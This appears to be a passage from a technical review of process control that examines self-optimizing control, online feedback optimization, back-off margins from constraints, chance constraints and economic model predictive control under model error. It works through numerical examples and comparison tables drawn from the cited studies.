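The plant now depends on the sensor instead of the model. If the heat meter reads 2% low, the plant runs about 2% over its limit, and the controller cannot detect this. Feedback does not protect a limit that has no online measurement.

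Feedback also acts only after the measurement has changed. Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues (2021) explain in *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* that how much this matters depends on the limit. Equipment can often exceed a thermal limit briefly without harm, and a valve physically cannot open past its limit. But the plant must never exceed limits that protect the system from collapse or destruction.

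### Choosing a variable when no limit is active

Any degrees of freedom left over by the active constraints also need controlled variables, which are harder to choose. A small example from Skogestad's group shows why. The objective is to minimize (u − d)², where u is the input and d is a disturbance, so the best input is always u = d, which makes the objective zero. The four candidate measurements are 0.1(u − d), 20u, 10u − 5d, and u. All four are zero at the optimum when d = 0, so each has a setpoint of zero.

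If the sensor is off by n, the controller brings the reading to zero but leaves the true value off by n. If the controlled variable is 10u − 5d, for example, then 10u − 5d = n, so u = 0.5d + 0.1n and the loss is (0.1n − 0.5d)². The last column of the table gives the largest loss over all disturbances and sensor errors with d² + n² ≤ 1.

| Variable held at zero | Resulting u − d | Loss, disturbance only (d = 1) | Loss, sensor error only (n = 1) | Worst combined loss |
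|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1(u − d) | 10n | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20u | 0.05n − d | 1 | 0.0025 | 1.0025 |
| 10u − 5d | 0.1n − 0.5d | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| u | n − d | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With a perfect sensor, 0.1(u − d) is the ideal choice because it is proportional to the gradient of the cost, 2(u − d), which is zero at the optimum for every disturbance. With a realistic sensor it is by far the worst, because its gain is so small that a sensor error of 1 moves the input by 10. In *Optimal Selection of Controlled Variables*, Halvorsen, Skogestad and colleagues also calculated the losses for the first three variables when d and n can each reach 1 at the same time. The losses were 100, 1.1025 and 0.36, so the ranking stayed the same.

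A good controlled variable has an optimal value that hardly depends on disturbances, is easy to measure and control accurately, and responds strongly to the input. If a plant needs several, they should not be closely correlated.

The cost itself fails the last of the single-variable tests, because its slope is zero at the optimum. Without its safety limit, the one-variable plant has a maximum profit of 4.5. If an optimistic model led the engineers to set a profit target of 4.6, the controller would keep changing the feed and never reach it. A target of 4.4 has two solutions, at feeds of 1.28 and 1.72, and at both the plant earns 0.1 less than its maximum.

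### Combining measurements

Two mediocre measurements can make a good controlled variable together. Alstad and Skogestad, in *Null Space Method for Selecting Optimal Measurement Combinations as Controlled Variables*, start from how the optimal values of the measurements y change with the disturbances, which for small disturbances is y_opt = Fd. They then look for a combination c = Hy with

HF = 0,

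so that the optimal value of c does not change at all. Such a combination exists if there are at least as many independent measurements as inputs and disturbances together.

In the small example, the optimal input is u = d, so the optimal value of 20u is 20d and that of 10u − 5d is 5d. Four times the second minus the first is therefore always zero at the optimum. Written out, the combination is

4(10u − 5d) − 20u = 20(u − d).

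This combination is also proportional to the gradient, but its gain is 200 times that of the first candidate. Its worst loss is 0.0425, about a sixth of the loss from the best single measurement. Alstad, Skogestad and Hori derived a formula that minimizes the combined loss from disturbances and sensor errors (*Optimal measurement combinations as controlled variables*, 2008). The formula lowers the loss only to 0.0406 with the same two measurements and to 0.0405 with all four.

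The null-space method ignores sensor error, which can lead to a poor choice of measurements. In one of Skogestad's examples, the temperature of a column's product is measured as 0.01(u − d) and a temperature inside the column as u − 0.8d. The method uses only the first measurement, because its optimal value never changes. A sensor error of 1 then causes a loss of 10,000. Holding only the second measurement constant gives a worst-case loss of 1.04, and the formula that includes sensor error gives that measurement almost all the weight.

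Alstad and Skogestad tested the null-space method on a simulated Petlyuk column, which separates three products in a single shell with a dividing wall. The aim was to minimize vapor flow and therefore energy use. Three of the five degrees of freedom hold the product purities, and the other two determine how liquid and vapor split at the wall. Setting the vapor flow to a calculated minimum would not work, because the column cannot meet its purities if the calculated value is even slightly too low.

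| Held constant, besides the three purities | Largest energy loss from a disturbance | Largest energy loss from measurement error |
|---|---|---|
| Two combinations of six temperatures | 0.21% | 0.02% |
| Vapor split and one combination of six temperatures | 0.22% | 0.08% |
| Vapor split and a temperature difference across the wall | 11.9% | 0.21% |
| Vapor split and liquid split | 95% | 9.3% |

The researchers prefer the second arrangement because operators probably cannot adjust the vapor split on a real column. They calculated the weights and the losses from models of the column, so the test covers disturbances and sensor errors but not errors in the form of the model equations.

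### What the model still decides

Self-optimizing control uses the model only offline, to choose the variables, weights and setpoints. Model errors at that stage remain in the control system. Suppose that, in the small example, the model gives the third measurement as 10u − 4d, while in the plant it is 10u − 5d. The null-space method then holds 10 times this measurement minus 3 times the other, and the plant settles at u = 1.25d. With d = 1 and no sensor error, the loss is 0.0625, compared with zero for the right weights and 0.25 for the third measurement alone. Even with this moderate model error, the combination performs better than any single measurement from a good sensor with a reasonable gain.

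An error in the setpoint can do more harm, because it causes a loss even when nothing disturbs the plant. If the straight-line yield model puts the optimum of the one-variable plant at u = 2 instead of 1.5, feedback will keep the plant at 2.

Price changes are another problem because they move the optimum without affecting any flow or temperature. When running costs in the one-variable plant triple, the unconstrained optimal feed halves, but the measurements stay the same. Alstad and Skogestad suggest correcting the setpoints directly whenever a price changes, again using sensitivities from the model.

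The set of active constraints can also change, and each set needs its own controlled variables. Sometimes a selector is enough. In the distillation column with fixed prices, the vapor limit becomes active only at high feed. One controller can calculate the vapor flow that holds a self-optimizing variable at its setpoint, and a minimum selector then passes on the smaller of that flow and the maximum. For harder cases, Skogestad lists MPC with a cost function that switches with the active set, and controllers that adjust the Lagrange multipliers until the measured limits hold. The second approach finds the active constraints automatically but controls them slowly. Alstad and Skogestad accept that RTO combined with MPC may be better where the active set changes often.

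### Online feedback optimization

Instead of holding fixed setpoints, a controller can keep moving the plant downhill in cost, using measured outputs where a numerical algorithm would use predicted ones. This is online feedback optimization. In the basic version that Hauswirth and colleagues describe, the cost Φ depends on the output y, and the input changes at the rate

du/dt = −ε ∇h(u)ᵀ ∇Φ(y)ᵀ,

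where h is the map from inputs to settled outputs and ε is the controller's gain. The controller needs the sensitivities ∇h but not h itself. If a disturbance adds a constant to the output, the measurement already includes it, so nobody has to estimate it.

If the sensitivities come from a model, they still contain its slope errors. In the one-variable plant, the cost is u² − y, where y is the yield, so its slope is 2u minus the sensitivity of the yield to u. The measured yield does not appear in this expression. If the model gives a constant sensitivity of 4, the plant settles at u = 2, the same false optimum that the two-step approach found.

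The measurement does help at a limit. Versions that handle constraints allow a step Δu only if the measured heat plus the sensitivity times Δu stays within 1. Once the measured heat reaches 1, they allow no further increase in u, whatever positive sensitivity the engineers assumed. A wrong sensitivity can still permit too large a step before then. At u = 0.8, where the true sensitivity is 1.6, an assumed value of 1.2 permits a move to u = 1.1, where the heat is 21% over the limit.

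The gain must also be chosen carefully. Hauswirth and colleagues simulated a plant that oscillates before it settles, using an objective function with two equally good minima. From the same starting point, the plant reached one minimum or the other, or became unstable, depending on the gain.

Engineers usually tune such controllers by repeated experiments on the plant. *Adaptive Tuning of Online Feedback Optimization for Process Control Applications* (Zagorowska, Ortmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that instead adjusts the step size and input scaling during operation, using derivatives the controller already has. On a test problem with two inputs, the method reached the optimum in 5 iterations, compared with 82 for a fixed step of 0.01, and stayed within the limits. It was also faster in a simulation of five oil wells that share a limited supply of injected gas. The method assumes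 the sensitivities are known, and engineers still have to choose a maximum step small enough for the linear prediction of the limits to hold. Both tests were simulations, and neither included wrong sensitivities.

### A controlled variable learned by reinforcement learning

Linear combinations work best near the operating point they were designed for. Zhuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*, instead used a neural network f and defined the controlled variable as c = u − f(y), so that holding c at zero makes the valve opening u follow the network's output. They trained f by reinforcement learning on a simulated stirred-tank reactor whose feed temperature varied randomly. The network's inputs y were only the reactor and jacket temperatures, because concentration is difficult to measure in real time. The reward penalized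 valve opening and deviations from a target concentration.

The average reward was −0.84, a modest improvement on the −0.90 of an earlier network trained on steady-state optima, and it varied less. A third controller, labeled RTO, scored −3.23, but it held a single jacket temperature optimized for one feed temperature and never reoptimized. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the method compares with a working RTO system.

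To test mismatch, Zhuo and colleagues reduced the reactor volume from 7.08 to 6.90 m³ and continued training the pretrained policy. It did better than a policy trained from scratch on the changed reactor. But a 2.5% change in volume is a mild parametric error. The further training also uses a reward that depends on the concentration, which a real plant would have to measure with an analyser or estimate from a model.

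## Back-off margins from constraints

A back-off is a deliberate margin between the operating point and a constraint. Plants need one even under feedback control, because the controller holds the measured value at its setpoint and the true value can differ. Govatsmark and Skogestad, in *Selection of Controlled Variables and Robust Setpoints*, give the example of a pressure that must not exceed 10 bar and a reading that can be off by 0.2 bar. To guarantee staying within the limit, the plant has to run at 9.8 bar.

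Govatsmark and Skogestad separate measurement error, the gap between the true and measured values, from control error, the gap between the measured value and the setpoint. A controller with integral action removes the control error once the plant settles. A limit that applies only at steady state or on average, such as product purity, therefore needs a margin mainly for measurement error. A maximum pressure applies at every moment, so its margin must also cover the largest swing during a disturbance. Limits on inputs often need no margin, since a valve can be fully closed. They add that if the stated limit already allows for measurement error, the optimizer should not subtract it again.

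Variables that are not at a limit can need back-off too, because a setpoint that is best under normal conditions may leave no way to run the plant within its limits after a large disturbance. In one simulated process with a reactor, a separator and a recycle stream, some control schemes failed in this way at the nominal setpoints but worked at a reasonable loss with adjusted setpoints.

### From plant design to online optimization

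The idea of back-off grew out of research on designing a plant and its control system together. *Profitable and dynamically feasible operating point selection for constrained processes* (Nabil, Narasimhan and Skogestad, 2014) traces it to a 1991 method by Narraway, Perkins and Barton. The method calculated how much back-off each plant design would need for the largest disturbance over a range of frequencies, then compared the designs on profit after back-off. *Selection of process control structure based on linear dynamic economics* (Narraway and Perkins, 1993) extended the method to choosing which quantities to measure and which to manipulate. These early versions handled one disturbance at a time.

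Loeblein and Perkins brought back-off into RTO, where errors in the fitted parameters also matter. In *Structural design for on-line process optimization* (1999), they analyzed the economics of RTO combined with MPC. In 2005, Peng, Manthanwar and Chmielewski replaced the largest disturbance with a random one of known variance and calculated the region in which the plant would stay with a chosen probability. In *Economic Based Control System Design*, Chmielewski presents this as a way to quantify the "strong, but vague" relationship between control performance and profit.

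Stochastic MPC applies the same idea to every step of its prediction. It requires each limit to hold with a stated probability, and it usually replaces that requirement with an ordinary limit tightened by a margin.

### The size and price of a margin

A chance constraint requires the plant to respect a limit with at least a stated probability:

P(Gₚ(u) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the permitted probability of a violation. If the model's error in the limit is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, this is the same as requiring

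G(u) + zσ ≤ 0.

The margin is zσ, where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable stays below with probability 1 − α. For 95%, z is 1.645, and for 99% it is 2.326. The margin worsens the optimal objective by approximately μzσ, where μ is the constraint's multiplier.

If engineers know the variance of the error but not the shape of its distribution, they need a larger margin. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) uses √((1 − α)/α) in place of z, which is safe for any distribution with that mean and variance. The next table applies both formulas to the one-variable plant with a feed limit of 1, a multiplier of 2 and σ = 0.05.

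| Permitted violations | Margin, normal errors | Profit lost | Margin, unknown distribution | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.082 | 4.5% | 0.218 | 13% |
| 1% | 0.116 | 6.5% | 0.497 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 0.155 | 8.9% | 1.58 | the plant cannot run |

If the errors are normally distributed, a higher probability of meeting the constraint requires only a fairly small increase in the margin. Without that assumption, a 99.9% guarantee requires a margin larger than the feed limit. The 2021 study therefore multiplies its margins by a tuned factor between 0 and 1.

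Nabil and colleagues tested the calculation on a simulated evaporator that concentrates a liquid to at least 35%. At the optimum without disturbances, profit is $693.41 an hour and the multiplier of the concentration limit is $229.36 an hour per percentage point. They assumed random variation of about 10% in the feed and cooling conditions and required 95% confidence. This moved the best operating concentration to 35.26% and reduced profit by $58.65 an hour. Multiplying the 0.26-point margin by the multiplier gives almost the same loss.

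The evaporator also has a degree of freedom that no constraint fixes, so multipliers alone don't give the full cost of backing off. Without the curvature term, the calculation cut the cooling water from 231 to 0.01 kg a minute, which the researchers call unrealistic.

### Tighter control permits smaller margins

The margin depends on how far disturbances move the constrained variable, and the controller can reduce that movement. Nabil and colleagues chose the controller and the operating point together so the plant could run as close to its limits as possible.

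| Evaporator | Product concentration | Profit per hour |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances, no margin | 35.00% | $693.41 |
| Margin with feedback control | 35.26% | $634.76 |
| Margin without feedback control | 39.75% | −$414.92 |

Without feedback, the same disturbances require a margin about 18 times as large, and the plant loses money. Another of their examples is a furnace that preheats reactor feed. Without control, no operating point could meet the limits. With control, the plant backed off from the minimum temperature and minimum carbon monoxide concentration but kept its feed at the maximum. Feed was the most valuable of the three, so the controller hardly adjusted it and used the fuel and furnace vent instead.

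A controller also needs spare actuator range to keep the back-off small. In a simple mechanical example, a force pushes a weight on a spring toward an upper limit on the weight's position. Raising the maximum force from 15 to 18 newtons cut the back-off from 0.36 to 0.17 meters.

Feedback matters more the further ahead an optimizer predicts. Suppose each step adds an independent error with standard deviation σ. Without correction, the standard deviation grows to 3σ after nine steps, but if feedback halves the deviation at every step, it levels off at about 1.15σ. An MPC calculation that leaves out future corrections therefore adds more margin than necessary.

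These calculations assume that the model is linear, that the plant's state is known exactly, and that disturbances are the only source of error. A real evaporator would need a larger margin.

### What a margin has to cover

In general, four kinds of error can carry a plant over a limit. Disturbances move the plant, measurement errors hide its true position, and parameter errors and structural errors shift the limit that the model predicts. If the first three are independent and have standard deviations σ_d, σ_m and σ_θ, they combine as

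σ² = σ_d² + σ_m² + σ_θ².

Suppose the errors affecting a pressure limit have standard deviations of 0.12 bar from disturbances, 0.04 bar from the sensor and 0.03 bar from a third source. The combined standard deviation is 0.13 bar, and the 95% margin is 0.21 bar. A perfect sensor would reduce the margin only to 0.20 bar, because disturbances cause most of the variance. Halving the effect of disturbances would reduce the margin to 0.13 bar.

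Structural error does not belong in that sum, because it does not vary randomly from day to day. If the model always underestimates the pressure by 0.1 bar at the chosen operating point, the margin shrinks by the full 0.1 bar, and the chance of a violation rises from 5% to 19%.

Engineers can use operating records to estimate the variation caused by disturbances, and calibration to estimate measurement error. Fitting a model gives an estimate of the uncertainty in its parameters, but Bunin and colleagues point out that reliable distributions or bounds for parameters may be very hard to obtain. They add that chance constraints and worst-case methods both assume the uncertainty is in the parameters, so neither is rigorous when the model's structure is wrong.

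The distribution of structural error is hard to estimate from plant data, which show the model's error only at points the plant has visited. The optimizer may choose a point elsewhere. Margins calculated at randomly chosen points can therefore fail at the points the optimizer chooses, as they did in the tests by Thind and colleagues.

### Three ways to set the margin

A worst-case, or robust, margin equals the largest error the engineers consider possible, as in the 9.8 bar example. If that bound is right, the plant never violates the limit. With several sources of error, the engineers assume that all reach their worst values together. If each of the three pressure errors could reach three standard deviations, the worst-case margin would be 0.57 bar, compared with 0.21 bar for a 95% chance constraint. Govatsmark and Skogestad limit the worst case to expected errors and assume that the safety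 system handles rare ones.

Probabilistic margins such as zσ are smaller than worst-case margins, but calculating them requires a variance, which in a nonlinear process depends on the controller and the margin itself. Engineers can instead simulate the controlled process many times with random disturbances and parameters, and adjust the margins until enough runs stay within the limits.

Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, did this for a simulated culture of blue-green algae that makes a pigment:

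1. They trained a controller without margins and simulated it.
2. For each limit and time, they set a starting margin equal to the difference between a high quantile of the simulated constraint value and its mean.
3. They multiplied the margins for each limit by a common factor, retrained the controller and simulated it again.
4. They searched for the factors that just met the required probability.

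The target was for 99% of batches to stay within every limit, with 99% confidence in that figure. A simulated success rate of exactly 99% would not be enough, because the true rate could be lower. With 1000 simulated batches, at most two may break a limit.

Tuning can bring back the selection effect. The 99% confidence applies to a single controller tested once, but the search took up to 13 rounds. If engineers keep whichever controller passes, the chance of accepting an inadequate one could rise from 1% to as much as 13%. Testing the final controller on fresh simulations avoids this.

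A similar approach works for MPC. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) uses a validation procedure to choose back-offs that account for model mismatch, disturbances and estimation error. The procedure gives probabilistic bounds on constraint violations. The paper adds no margin to input limits, because these usually represent real actuator limits.

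Tuning in simulation accounts only for the errors simulated. If the simulator's equations are wrong, a controller can pass every simulated test and still break a limit on the plant.

### Several limits at once

An individual chance constraint applies to one limit at one time. A joint chance constraint requires the plant to respect all its limits together, which is usually what engineers want. If a plant has five independent limits and respects each with 95% probability, it respects all five only 77% of the time.

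A simple remedy is to divide the permitted probability of violation among the limits. With five limits and 5% in total, each gets 1%, so z rises from 1.645 to 2.326. A batch with two limits that apply at 12 times has 24 conditions, so z rises to 2.87. This works however the errors are correlated, but the margins are larger than necessary when the correlation is strong, as it usually is between errors at neighboring times. Petsagkourakis and colleagues avoid the problem by counting a simulated batch as a success only if it stays within every limit at every time.

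### A margin for the best of five

The five feed arrangements need the same kind of correction. Each has a true limit of 100 tonnes per hour and an estimate with a standard deviation of 2. If the engineers fix one arrangement in advance, a 95% guarantee needs a margin of 1.645 × 2 = 3.29 tonnes per hour. If the optimizer picks the arrangement with the highest estimate, the plant is safe only when all five errors are below the margin. When the errors are independent, the probability of this is the fifth power of the probability for one error. For a 95% guarantee, each error must therefore stay below the margin with probability 0.95^(1/5), or 98.98%, which needs a margin of 2.32 × 2 = 4.64 tonnes per hour.

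| Arrangements compared | Violations with a margin of 3.29 t/h | Margin needed for 95% (t/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3.29 |
| 2 | 10% | 3.91 |
| 3 | 14% | 4.24 |
| 5 | 23% | 4.64 |
| 10 | 40% | 5.14 |

A margin of 3.29 is correct for any single arrangement but too small for the one the optimizer picks. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five arrangements need a margin of about 4.5, so this correlation reduces the required margin only a little. If the errors are perfectly correlated, 3.29 is enough.

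Comparing five arrangements still helps, even with the larger margin. The best of five estimates averages 102.33, so after subtracting the margin of 4.64, the plant runs at 97.7 tonnes per hour on average. With a single arrangement and a margin of 3.29, it runs at 96.7 at the same 5% risk. The highest of five estimates varies less than a single estimate, so the plant can run a little closer to its limit.

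Engineers can avoid the larger margin by measuring the chosen arrangement again and using only the new estimate. The new error did not affect the choice, so a margin of 3.29 is enough. They can also shrink the estimates toward a prior first, which is safe only if the prior is right. With the same prior as before, an estimate of 104 becomes 102, with a remaining standard deviation of 1.41. A margin of 2.33 then puts the feed at 99.7, compared with 99.4 for the selection-corrected margin and 100.7 for the uncorrected one.

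When the operating points form a continuous range, engineers can't simply count the alternatives. They can instead simulate the whole procedure repeatedly, each time drawing a random plant, fitting the model, optimizing it, and recording how far the result exceeds the true limit. The margin is the 95th percentile of these excesses. It accounts for the optimizer's tendency to select points where the model's errors are favorable, provided that the simulated plants differ from the model in the same ways as the real plant.

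### Product lost and violations avoided

Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, measured both effects in two simulated batch processes. One is the pigment culture, with limits on nitrate and on the ratio of product to biomass. The other is a reactor with a temperature limit of 420 K, for safety, and a volume limit of 800 liters. They trained controllers by reinforcement learning and tuned the margins on 1000 simulated batches. They also ran nonlinear MPC with nominal parameters and no margins. The permitted violation rate was 1% for the culture and 10% for the reactor.

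| Process and controller | Batches that broke a limit | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Culture, with margins | 1% | 0.166 |
| Culture, without margins | 82% | 0.169 |
| Culture, MPC without margins | 53% | 0.168 |
| Reactor, with margins | 9% | 532 |
| Reactor, without margins | 44% | 680 |
| Reactor, MPC without margins | 66% | 714 |

In the culture, the margins eliminated nearly all violations and reduced the product by 1.8%. In the reactor, they reduced the product by 22% and still left violations in one batch out of 11. That violation rate would be unacceptable for a temperature limit without a separate safety system. The formula for the loss from back-off suggests that the reactor's limits have larger multipliers or more variation, but Pan and colleagues did not report multipliers.

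Without margins, 77% of the culture's batches broke the nitrate limit, 24% broke the ratio limit, and 82% broke at least one of the two. This joint violation rate is close to what it would be if the two kinds of violation were independent.

Pan and colleagues conclude that their method compares favorably with MPC. The comparison is uneven because MPC with margins would also have had fewer violations. The researchers measured product instead of profit. They also drew the random parameters from the same model for tuning and testing, so they did not test structural error.

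### Do margins waste profit?

The main objection to back-off is that the margin reduces profit in every hour of operation, while the errors it guards against may be rare or small. A margin sized for the worst conditions is larger than needed most of the time. Nabil and colleagues partly address this by using a larger z for hard limits than for soft ones, where some violations are acceptable.

Another reply is that margins can shrink as data accumulate. Loeblein, Perkins and colleagues (1997), in *Performance Analysis of On-line Batch Optimization Systems*, calculated this effect for a reactor that has to finish its batch as quickly as possible. With the nominal parameters, the shortest batch takes 138.6 minutes. Two rate constants are uncertain by 5% to 6%, and the optimizer refits them and recalculates the margins four times during the batch. The table gives the average extra time compared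 with the true optimum, including the time the margins add.

| Measurement used for refitting | Average extra time |
|---|---|
| None (optimized offline) | 47.6 min |
| Concentration of diketene, a raw material | 39.1 min |
| Concentration of pyrrole, a raw material | 23.4 min |
| Concentration of the product | 17.9 min |

The best measurement cut the extra time by 62%, whereas measuring diketene cut it by only 18%. Data therefore need to be informative about the uncertain parameters to reduce the extra time that a margin adds. Loeblein and colleagues obtained these figures from an approximation of the reactor model, with no structural error.

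When a model has structural error, more data can make the plant less safe. In the one-variable plant, the heat release u² must not exceed 1. The model predicts a heat release of hu, and refitting it at u = 0.8 gives h = 0.8, which permits a feed of 1.25. Suppose the engineers measure the heat repeatedly at u = 0.8, with a measurement error of 0.04, and keep a 95% margin for the uncertainty in h.

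| Measurements at u = 0.8 | Margin in feed | Permitted feed | Heat above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 1.13 | 28% |
| 4 | 0.06 | 1.19 | 41% |
| 25 | 0.03 | 1.22 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.24 | 53% |

The margin shrinks because h becomes more certain, but the error is in the form of the equation. A measurement closer to the limit would reveal the error, because at u = 0.9 the model predicts a heat release of 0.72 and the plant releases 0.81.

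## Economic model predictive control near constraint boundaries

When RTO and MPC work together, the setpoint already includes the back-off, and the MPC layer holds the plant there. Economic MPC has no setpoint and optimizes profit directly at every control step, so the controller determines how close to a limit the plant runs. *Fundamentals of Economic Model Predictive Control* (Rawlings, Angeli and Bates, 2012) presents it as an alternative for the growing number of applications where choosing a setpoint and then controlling to it as separate steps is no longer optimal.

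### Tracking and economic objectives

Both kinds of MPC use a dynamic model x⁺ = f(x, u), where x is the plant's state, u is the input and x⁺ is the state one step later. They differ in the objective they sum over the N steps of each plan.

| Controller | Cost of one step |
|---|---|
| Tracking | ‖x − xₛ‖² + ‖u − uₛ‖², with weights |
| Economic | ℓ(x, u), the operating cost minus revenue |

Here (xₛ, uₛ) is the most profitable steady state. The tracking cost is zero at this point and rises with any deviation from it. Angeli, Amrit and Rawlings (2012) point out in *On average performance and stability of economic model predictive control* that the economic cost need not be lowest there. The plant may be able to pass through lower-cost states that it cannot hold.

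In the lecture slides *Economic Model Predictive Control*, Rawlings (2022) explains that after a disturbance, a company would want its plant to return quickly from an unprofitable state and slowly from a profitable one. A standard tracking cost cannot express this preference. In his simulation of a building's cooling system with varying electricity prices, the cost was 161.5 with the economic controller and 167.4 with the tracking controller.

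Tracking and economic objectives also treat uncertainty differently. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Tan, Mitsos and Cramer, 2026) uses a learned model that predicts each state with a mean m and a variance s². The expected tracking cost is (m − xₛ)² + s², so the controller avoids inputs with uncertain results. The economic objective is the expected amount of product, which is m, with no variance term. It doesn't discourage the controller from operating where the model is unreliable, so only the constraints offer protection. Tan and colleagues used chance constraints to keep a simulated polymerization reactor within 2 °C of its temperature setpoint. Within eight batches, the economic controller performed about as well as one with the exact model.

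### Why the plant may never settle

*Economic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, by Faulwasser, Grüne and Müller, describes a reactor that turns a raw material into a product and a waste product. At the best steady state, the product concentration is 0.0846 in dimensionless units. If the heating varies in a cycle, the concentration averages 0.0954, or 13% more. Economic MPC kept the reactor's state changing even though every plan it calculated ended at the best steady state.

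Plant operators may not want constant swings, because equipment is often not designed for them. In *Enforcing Convergence in Nonlinear Economic MPC*, Angeli, Amrit and Rawlings treat convergence as a trade-off with average performance. In the reactor, adding a penalty of 0.5(u − uₛ)² to the cost function made the plant settle but lost the extra product.

**Terminal conditions.** The requirement that each plan end at xₛ is a terminal constraint. It ensures that if the first optimization has a solution, so do all later ones. It also limits the average cost. At the next step, the controller could follow the rest of its current plan and add one step at xₛ. If V(x) is the lowest planned cost from state x, then

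V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) − ℓ(x, u) + ℓ(xₛ, uₛ).

Summing this inequality over T steps cancels every V term except the first and last. Divided by T, these two terms vanish as T grows, so the long-run average cost is at most ℓ(xₛ, uₛ). The proof holds only if the plant's next state is exactly the one the model predicted. Faulwasser and colleagues assume no plant-model mismatch throughout their survey, and Rawlings lists robustness to model error among the open questions.

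**Dissipativity.** Whether the plant settles depends on a property called dissipativity. It requires a function λ of the state, bounded from below, that satisfies

λ(f(x, u)) − λ(x) ≤ ℓ(x, u) − ℓ(xₛ, uₛ).

λ works like a stock of stored material. Whenever the plant runs more cheaply than at the best steady state, the right side is negative and the stock must fall. It cannot fall forever, so the plant cannot beat the steady state forever. If the inequality also holds with room to spare everywhere except at xₛ, economic MPC with a suitable terminal constraint brings the plant to xₛ and keeps it there. The cycling reactor has no such function.

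Dissipativity can also replace the terminal constraint if the horizon N is long enough. The plant then settles in a neighborhood of xₛ that shrinks as N grows. However, the proof in the survey assumes that the best steady state is strictly inside the limits, so it does not cover many of the plants where limits matter most.

An average constraint limits only the average of a quantity over time. If a plant's product goes to a large blending tank, for example, purer hours can make up for an impure one. *Stability and performance in transient average constrained economic MPC without terminal constraints* (2019) writes such a limit as h(x, u) ≤ 0 on average and adds a multiplier times h to the right side of the dissipativity condition. Individual samples can still exceed the limit, so an average constraint is unsuitable for preventing an explosion.

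### A gain error at the limit

Consider a plant with the model

x⁺ = 0.8x + u + w,

where w is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The state x must not exceed 10, and each unit of x earns one unit of profit. Without noise, no permitted state earns more than x = 10, so the dissipativity condition holds with λ = 0. The best steady state is x = 10 with u = 2.

The controller sets u = 10 − 0.8x at every step, which puts the predicted value at exactly 10. The plant then reaches 10 + w, so half the samples exceed the limit even though the model is perfect.

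Now suppose that the real gain of u is 1.1 instead of 1. The plant follows

x⁺ = 0.8x + 1.1(10 − 0.8x) + w = 11 − 0.08x + w.

Its mean is 11/1.08 = 10.19, and about 57% of samples exceed the limit. With a fixed input of u = 2, the mean would be 2.2/0.2 = 11, the standard deviation would rise to 1.67, and 73% of samples would exceed the limit.

Feedback therefore removes about four-fifths of the shift in the mean. The rest remains because the controller starts each prediction from the latest measurement but still uses the same incorrect gain.

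### Soft constraints and disturbance estimates

A hard limit can leave the controller without a solution. If the valve in the example cannot reduce u below 1.5, no input brings the predicted value down to 10 after a reading above 10.625. A soft constraint allows the prediction to exceed the limit by an amount ε ≥ 0 and adds a penalty cε to the cost.

The penalty c must be larger than the limit's multiplier, which is 1 here, or exceeding the limit would improve the objective. With a larger c, the controller always finds an input, and it behaves as it would with a hard limit whenever the hard-limit problem has a solution. Half of the samples still exceed the limit, because the penalty applies only to the prediction. If the controller instead penalized the expected excess, including noise, the best target would have a violation probability of 1/c. A penalty of 20 would then put 5% of samples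 over the limit.

Valábek, Horváthová and Klaučo (2025), in *Deep Koopman Economic Model Predictive Control of a Pasteurisation Unit*, set such penalties from prices. Product that is too cool has to be discarded. The first half degree below the controller's minimum temperature carries a small penalty, and the penalty per degree is about 80 times as large beyond that. This creates a small back-off that the controller can use up during a disturbance. In simulations with a failing feed pump and a cold batch, using a neural-network model instead of a conventional linear one reduced total cost by 32%. The simulated plant was itself a neural network fitted to the same laboratory data, so a controller using a similar network may do better on it than on the real unit.

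Their controller also estimates a disturbance d and adds it to each prediction, which in the example becomes 0.8x + u + d. After each step, the controller moves d by a fifth of the latest prediction error. The mean returns to exactly 10 despite the wrong gain, and violations fall from 57% to 50%.

The estimate also reacts to noise, which raises the standard deviation of x from 1.00 to 1.07. Correcting with this estimate is enough for an average constraint, but a limit on every sample still needs a margin. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* therefore combines this kind of correction with back-off and soft constraints.

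### Stochastic and tube-based control

In the example, stochastic MPC must aim for 8.36 to keep violations to 5%. With the real gain of 1.1, violations rise to 7% because the margin accounts only for noise.

*Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (Paulson and Buehler, 2015) handles several limits together while keeping the inputs within hard bounds. It uses the larger margin, which is meant for noise of unknown distribution and would lower the target in the example to 5.64. It also softens the chance constraints so that a solution always exists, but the stated probability may not hold when the controller uses the slack.

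Tube-based MPC replaces the probability with a worst case. The controller plans a central path and calculates a tube around it that contains every path the plant could take under feedback. The whole tube must stay within the limits. If the noise in the example never exceeds 3 and the gain is wrong by at most 10%, the tube extends 3.4 above the target: 3 for noise and up to 0.4 for the gain error, since the input stays below about 4. The target is then 6.6, which yields a third less profit than 10, and the plant stays within its limit as long as those assumptions hold.

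The next table compares the controllers when the real gain is 1.1 and the noise is normally distributed.

| Controller | Predicted value | Average x | Samples over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed input, no feedback | 10 | 11 | 73% |
| Economic MPC, hard or soft limit | 10 | 10.19 | 57% |
| Economic MPC with disturbance estimate | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Stochastic, 5% permitted | 8.36 | 8.51 | 7% |
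| Tube-based | 6.6 | 6.72 | 0.05% |

The tube's 0.05% comes from noise that occasionally exceeds the assumed maximum of 3.

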